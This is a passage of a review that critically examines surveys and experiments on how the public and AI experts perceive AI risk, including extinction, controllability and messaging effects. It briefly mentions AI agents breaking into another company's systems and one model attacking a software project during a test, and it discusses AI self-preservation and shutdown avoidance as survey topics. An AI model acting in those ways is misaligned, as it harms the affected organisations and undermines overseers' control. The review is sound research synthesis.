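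People who read about existential risk became more inclined to think that AI could cause it. Compared with the group that read nothing, their ratings were 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of things tested. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses.)

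Concern about immediate harms rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points on the same five-point question, when it should have fallen if worry about extinction crowds out other worries. The only result that went the way the critics predicted came from the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. That difference just missed significance after correction. The third experiment had more people and asked each of them about every harm instead of one chosen at random. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, although it was the largest effect that Hoes and Gilardi report on any ten-point question.

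Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened. Human extinction would presumably have more impact than biased software. Participants may have underrated its impact because they didn't expect it to happen, even though the question told them to suppose it had. If so, they were mixing up likelihood and severity, which can happen even when a survey asks about each separately.

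Gilardi concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" That is fair for individuals, who seem able to worry about two things at once. Institutions may be different, because a ministry has a limited budget and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The experiments therefore don't refute the complaint about politicians, though it still lacks evidence.

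### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what audience members thought before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The event lasted about an hour, much longer than the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. Nate Soares summarized the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

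About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Half of the 89 worked outside universities, 15 percent were retired, and only four were undergraduates. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts in it.

Attendees were already worried before the talk. The first question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent band before the talk to the 60 to 80 percent band after it, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93 percent, which left little room to rise, and it reached 96 percent.

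| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as expected of people hearing the arguments for the first time. But the numbers are small. Sixty percent of 15 people is nine people, and the fall among the experts is two people. Kestin and Soares wonder whether experts got more out of Kestin's question about whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, but a change of two people may be due to chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* gave experts texts chosen at random, which is a better design.

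The Harvard survey had no control group, which would have been similar people who answered both surveys with an hour on some other subject in between. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just been listening to, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Others may have given a different answer simply because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the ones who were less impressed. (Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the paper.)

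Kestin and Soares report odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real shift, which sounds as if it should settle the matter. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The figure compares how probable that split is if people really do move up 29 times in 35 with how probable it is if they are equally likely to move either way:

$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}}\approx 3{,}734$$

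So chance is a very poor explanation. But the figure would be exactly the same if all 29 had been polite.

### Echoes and amplifiers

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the American nonprofit FrameWorks Institute, is a guide for campaigners who want the public to notice that AI can reproduce society's biases. Between 2022 and 2024, before most people had come across an AI agent, the institute interviewed 100 people, held six focus groups and ran survey experiments with 7,867 adults.

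Its researchers began with seven metaphors, including steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. It now recommends two metaphors about sound, that AI "echoes" the biases in its data and that it "amplifies" them. The amplifier worked well in interviews. People worked out for themselves that AI would boost any bias in the data, as an amplifier boosts whatever passes through it, which is the kind of inference Gentner describes. They went on to suggest remedies such as regulation and better training for programmers.

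The survey results are less impressive. Participants looked at a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. The amplifier message lowered belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent. The echo message had no clear effect until the researchers added that powerful people control AI, and then it raised belief that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent. The added claim may have had more influence than the echo. The experiments also didn't test the same message in plain words, a comparison that Steen and colleagues wanted in the crime studies.

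The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages in these surveys, each on several outcomes, and its methods supplement gives effect sizes only for results that support its recommendations. With that many tests, a few messages would look effective by chance. The institute also asked about policies, such as requiring companies to publish audits of their data, but the supplement gives only effects on beliefs.

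A definition of AI had more to do with people's fear of it than either metaphor did. Some people in the interviews and focus groups had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured after reading that AI finds patterns in data but is not aware or conscious as humans are. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success, because it thinks people are mistaken to see AI as an intelligent being that threatens humanity. In its toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute tells campaigners to avoid metaphors that imply AI "thinks" or "decides" on its own.

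But the main arguments about misalignment don't depend on consciousness. The definition probably makes the film version of the threat, in which the machine becomes conscious, less believable, but it gives people no information about whether operators can keep control of an agent. Someone who stops worrying after reading it has dropped a bad reason for worry without considering the better ones.

### Fear, hope and regulation

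People who come to see more danger in AI may not want different policies. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that asked people about both the danger and the policies. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

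The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Nine percent of people who read the frightening article called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers also found this article less credible, which may have reduced its effect.

The order changed when Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of every article supported this more than the control group did, and support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary under Roniger's post nevertheless states that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation, when the study shows only that hope did at least roughly as well as fear.

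Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well because its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work. But the frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. These results are consistent, because people only have to think AI is dangerous to want a pause, but to want a regulator they also have to think it could do something about the danger.

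The explanation is less certain than the results, because it relies on what people said they had felt and believed after reading. Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, and people who already favoured regulation may have been easier to frighten. There was also only one article for each tone, so, as a commenter pointed out, some other difference between the articles could be responsible. The hopeful article, for example, told people about solutions. Roniger also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

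Roniger suggested that future studies compare analogies with technical explanations and sample scenarios. A pilot by Noah Wilson used a three-minute explainer based on Cotra's story of a child who inherits a company. After reading it, 52 percent of people were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. But the pilot tested only one explainer, so we can't tell whether the story of the child made any difference.

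Messages can change support for AI policies without mentioning extinction. In *"Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI"*, an experiment in a national survey, people who read about AI as social progress were more supportive of it, on questions about developing, funding and banning AI, than people who read about it as Pandora's box. Pictures had no effect, even those of menacing AIs from films, perhaps because everybody had already seen them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. This is a clearer effect on policy support than Pauketat and colleagues found when they described an AI as autonomous, possibly because these messages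 were about whether AI does good or harm, which bears directly on whether to restrict it.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners also want people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

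Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result, since the theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

Forcing people to choose is a good way to separate messages that they would rate highly if they saw them one at a time. But the scores are only relative, because they depend on how often people pick each message as best and how often as worst. Some messages have to score badly, even if all 18 would have persuaded people to contact their representatives. And since there was no control group that read no messages, the test can't show that a message about jobs would make anyone act, or that a message about extinction would discourage anyone.

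Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and advise on how to mobilise the public. They propose recruiting people through worries about jobs and children, then turning that pressure into laws that would also help against a catastrophe, such as safety tests before a system's release. They admit that such a campaign could end with only age limits on chatbots. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore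 lead more people to take classes than to sign petitions.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, and Roniger's results count against it, because people who read the frightening article saw more risk and became more willing to support a pause. It seems more likely that people accept the message but care more about something else. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues.

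Campaigners may not have to choose between the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on messages the consultancy tested on focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. It recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems, and only then raising future catastrophes. This may be good advice, but a focus group can't measure how many people a message persuades or whether the order matters.

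### After the survey

The experiments measured immediate reactions. People read something and answered questions in the same session, and the Harvard audience answered before going home. None of these researchers reports asking the same people again weeks later, after they had read other news and perhaps argued about AI. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale could fade in that time, or it could grow if the first article made people pay more attention to later ones.

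There is even less evidence about whether these messages lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only how people judged the risks. Readers of Roniger's frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say that in the next six months they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk. Roniger had one summer to write the dissertation, so there was no follow-up to check whether they did.

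## What AI experts imagine and which threats they expect

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI systems will become. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, often called P(doom), at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. They may picture advanced AI differently, know different arguments, or expect progress at different speeds.

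### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looking for differences in how they pictured AI and for gaps in their knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent answered. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and members of a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. The fellowship members made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

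Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
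| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
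| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were more likely to think that people can always turn it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Experts who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

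These are clusters of beliefs, not camps of experts. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many experts held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people overstate them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field describes the second outlook as seeing AI as more like a species than a tool, but none of the nine statements mentions species.

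The statement that people can always turn AI off produced one of the widest gaps, averaging 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. The academics' average is close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they were divided rather than confident. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, or about ten people, but all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed and none agreed. The result is clear, but it probably covers only seven people, most of whom had been on the same fellowship.

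Safety researchers and academics disagreed much less about whether AI will be a tool without goals of its own, the statement closest to an image of AI, than about the off switch. They also gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation. They differed mainly over whether people will be able to control AI, and it is hard to see how an image of AI alone could explain that. The correlations also cannot show whether the image or the fear came first.

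### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field suspects that many sceptics just haven't come across alignment research. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the body of the paper, 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37 percent therefore knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it could be much higher.

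Experts who knew the vocabulary were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15 percent thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among the rest, 41 percent did. Safety researchers account for some of this gap, but probably not all. If all seven were among the roughly 26 people who knew the term, about 4 of the other 19 agreed, which is still only around a fifth. But worried people also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. (People who are afraid of flying often know a lot about turbulence.)

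A better test is to show experts the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts and then asked about the nine statements again. One text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The last was a *WIRED* article about misuse of AI, which served as the baseline because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

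Readers found Russell the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have robust worldviews. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a large effect, with a $d$ of about 0.85 or more. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts kept their views or changed them slightly.

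### What researchers said in interviews

Field took the nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022, and had picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Of the 97, 83 agreed to share their transcripts on the website *Interviews*. The invitations did not mention AI safety, so they should not have attracted mainly people who were worried about it. But Gates said in an online comment that few people replied and that those who did were probably friendlier than most.

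Gates asked the researchers about two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers disagreed about both. Some expected the normal course of AI development to solve the first problem, or thought that companies would catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. The most common replies to the second argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system.

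The reply about design treats AI as an ordinary program with whatever goals its programmers gave it. The replies about testing and oversight are about what people do, so someone who thinks of AI as an alien mind could give them too. Since those replies were given, Mythos 5's attack on a software project has made testing look less reassuring, because the attack happened during a test.

The interviews give only modest support to the idea that sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 41 percent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, and those who had were slightly more likely to accept the first argument. Thirty people accepted it although they had never heard of the field. Five or six months later, 51 percent of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A long conversation may change beliefs more than a short text, but people who have spent an hour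 in an interview may also be inclined to say it was worthwhile.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The two groups disagreed strongly about AI.

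In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and it reported the findings in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

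| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

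The estimates hardly converged, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed theirs. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although a commenter on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The participants had spent weeks on the subject, so unfamiliarity can't explain most of their disagreement, even if it explains some of the answers in Field's survey.

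Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to bring a sceptic from 0.12 percent to 20 percent:

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0012/0.9988}\approx 208$$

The evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

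### Would agreement about progress be enough?

Both sides thought AI able to do nearly all economically valuable thinking would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people at everything, which helps explain why their dates for AI taking over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would commonly develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

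In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their May and June 2026 forecasts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, a fivefold difference. At the end of the 2023 project, the worried participants' estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. The two projects asked about different disasters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that different expectations about the speed of progress over the next few years explain only a small part of such a gap.

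Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to be settled from the 2022 tournament. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

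This seems to be only weak evidence for the worried side, even though superforecasters made up most of the sceptics in 2023. Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. Many of those questions had nothing to do with AI, and correctly forecasting the price of green hydrogen, for example, does not show much insight into whether AI will kill everyone.

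Experts and superforecasters now expect similar progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, where AGI means affordable AI that beats even very good human professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts did.

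The AGI dates are partly predictions about colleagues' opinions, because the question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its reporting of an earlier, similarly framed question.

The panel may still be underestimating AI. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

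Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which people overlook when they sort experts into optimists and doomers.

### Where the experts start

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the disagreement in 2023 often came from views about the world that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity was unlikely to die out quickly. The worried participants reasoned from the history of species. Many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents, and these participants thought people could expect something similar once AI was much more capable than humans.

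This is the best evidence that an image of AI matters to experts' forecasts. The species comparison gives a high starting estimate, and eight weeks of argument hardly moved it. But the sceptics started from a view of history rather than a rival image of AI. That view resembles the reasoning in "AI as Normal Technology", and someone could hold it while thinking AI is a very strange kind of mind. The evidence is only the institute's interpretation of what 22 people said. The institute recruited them because they disagreed, and it did not randomly assign anyone a starting comparison.

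The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter suggested this might be because of the position they were defending. A sceptic can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, whereas a worried person has to explain why the future will be different, which takes several steps. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. Both points seem right, and both could hold even if the two sides pictured AI the same way.

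Some researchers may not have a developed picture of advanced AI. The forum essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most people in machine learning have no confident theory of why things will go well, and just assume they will until there is "overwhelming evidence to the contrary". If that is right, such researchers may form an opinion on the spot when asked whether they think of AI as a tool or an agent.

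Experts may also take their views from one another. In the 2023 project, one of the questions both groups found most informative was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers can be sensible, since they may have noticed something. But it also means that a network of friends could share an image of AI and a forecast without either having led to the other. Neither study can rule this out, because Field found most of the safety researchers through one fellowship and the institute found its worried participants through one movement.

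### Which harms experts expect

Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. None of these requires an AI system with aims of its own, so experts who see AI as a tool can expect them as readily as those who see it as an agent.

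The wording of a survey can also make experts look more or less worried about extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main answer. In an earlier survey that Field cites, roughly 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Both results can be true, because someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

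The word "catastrophic" causes similar trouble. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 percent if progress is rapid and 0.08 percent if it is slow. Most of the difference is probably because the MIT panel counted much smaller disasters as catastrophes, though it may also have been more pessimistic.

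## What the public imagines and how it differs from experts

Writers on AI risk compare AI to aliens, monsters and nations of geniuses, but most Americans choose something more familiar. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. After removing 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 usable metaphors.

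### What Americans say AI is like

Cheng and colleagues sorted the metaphors using a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Software gathered most of the metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers read and merged into 20 groups. The "synthesizer" group, for example, includes both stringing ideas together and a chef combining ingredients. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted no group.

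The largest groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) or a robot (8 percent). Smaller groups compared it to a child (4 percent), an animal (2 percent) or a god (1 percent). The smallest group, 57 people, called AI a thief of other people's work or of their jobs.

None of the survey's 20 groups is for aliens, hostile programs or civilisations. The Terminator appears, but in the robot group. The animal group includes "a tame wolf" that is cool but could be dangerous, much like Cotra's chimpanzee. A few people may have mentioned aliens and been placed in another group or in none, so the survey shows only that such answers were uncommon.

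The survey also asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, not for how it might do harm. Someone asked how a car works will describe the engine, even if they fear crashes. The metaphors are therefore good evidence of people's everyday mental models but poor evidence of their fears. The data also end in August 2024, before most people had come across an AI agent.

The metaphors became more human-like over time. Cheng and colleagues measured this by having a language model estimate how well "he", "she" and "it" would fit in place of "AI":

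$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

The metaphor "AI is a teacher" scores above zero, and so counts as human-like, because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". Human-likeness rose by 34 percent over the period, as comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The metaphors also became 41 percent warmer, meaning closer to words such as "friendly" and "kind", while their competence score fell by 8 percent. The warmth score is more believable as an average than for any single answer, since "Shoddy thief" scored as warm.

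People who compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant tended to trust it more, but the comparison may not have produced the trust. People who already like AI may be more inclined to call it a friend. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, watching a video that presented language models as companions did not make people trust them more.

Prolific's users may also be unusually relaxed about AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 Americans recruited to match the census more closely. Of the Prolific users, 64 percent had talked to a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the other group. The Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, and differences in age, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain that gap. In a survey of a more typical group, more people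 might therefore have compared AI to a wolf.

### Databases and feelings

Many people who call AI a search engine seem to mean it literally. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a poll on what AI does when it answers a question. Only 28 percent of respondents chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45 percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6 percent thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent choosing the right answer and 44 percent choosing the database.

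People who picture AI as a database have reason to worry about privacy and false information, because a database can contain errors and somebody can steal it or tamper with it. They have hardly any reason to worry about misalignment, because a database can't behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Knowing that AI actually produces its output one piece at a time doesn't settle much about danger either, since the same process can write a birthday poem or the commands an agent uses to break into a company's computers.

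Other people attribute much more of an inner life to AI than a database has. The AIMS survey has asked Americans about sentient AI since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the first nationally representative survey on the topic. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the late 2024 wave, 17 percent of the more representative group said sentient AI already exists, 45 percent said it doesn't, and 38 percent were not sure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

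These are separate polls, so they don't show how many people believe both that a chatbot looks things up and that it might have feelings. Some probably do, since people can hold conflicting mental models without noticing.

### Extinction in the polls

In 2023 the Sentience Institute added questions about catastrophe to its AIMS survey. It found that 48 percent of Americans were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 52 percent were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race on Earth. Sixty-three percent supported banning AI that is smarter than humans.

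In the same survey, 71 percent of people said yes when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI down, and 37 percent said yes when asked instead whether they opposed it. These figures add up to 108 percent, so some people evidently agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which probably inflated the figures for extinction too. The 27 percent in the 2026 poll that Jain describes is lower, but that poll used different wording and a different group of people, so it doesn't show that fear of extinction has faded.

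The public also expected powerful AI very soon. The median answers in the 2023 AIMS survey were two years until artificial general intelligence and five until superintelligence. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus then expected general intelligence in 2032, and the overall forecast in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The AIMS questions did not define general intelligence or superintelligence, so some respondents may have thought ChatGPT was already close to general intelligence. Still, experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, so the public's forecasts are not obviously worse than theirs.

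General worry about AI is easier to track than fear of extinction. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49 percent used chatbots and 40 percent thought AI would make society worse. According to Good Morning America, 63 percent in Pew's survey said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. A person can answer "too quickly" because they worry about extinction, lost jobs or homework.

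### Seventy-one statements about the next ten years

The most detailed comparison that asked the public and experts the same questions is a German study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (*AI & Society*, 2026). It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also from Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. An earlier version, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), contains the scores for every statement.

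People rated each statement on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the six points to scores of −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. A likelihood score of −20 therefore means that people leaned slightly towards "will not happen", not that they saw a 40 percent chance.

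| Average over all 71 statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Compared with the public, experts expected AI to do more and found it less risky and more useful. Even so, their average rating of its overall value was slightly below zero.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
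|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 27 | 51 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| flies aeroplanes by itself | 45 | 25 | −13 | 37 |
| helps us to have better relationships | 0 | −46 | −31 | 33 |
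| is humorous | 44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |

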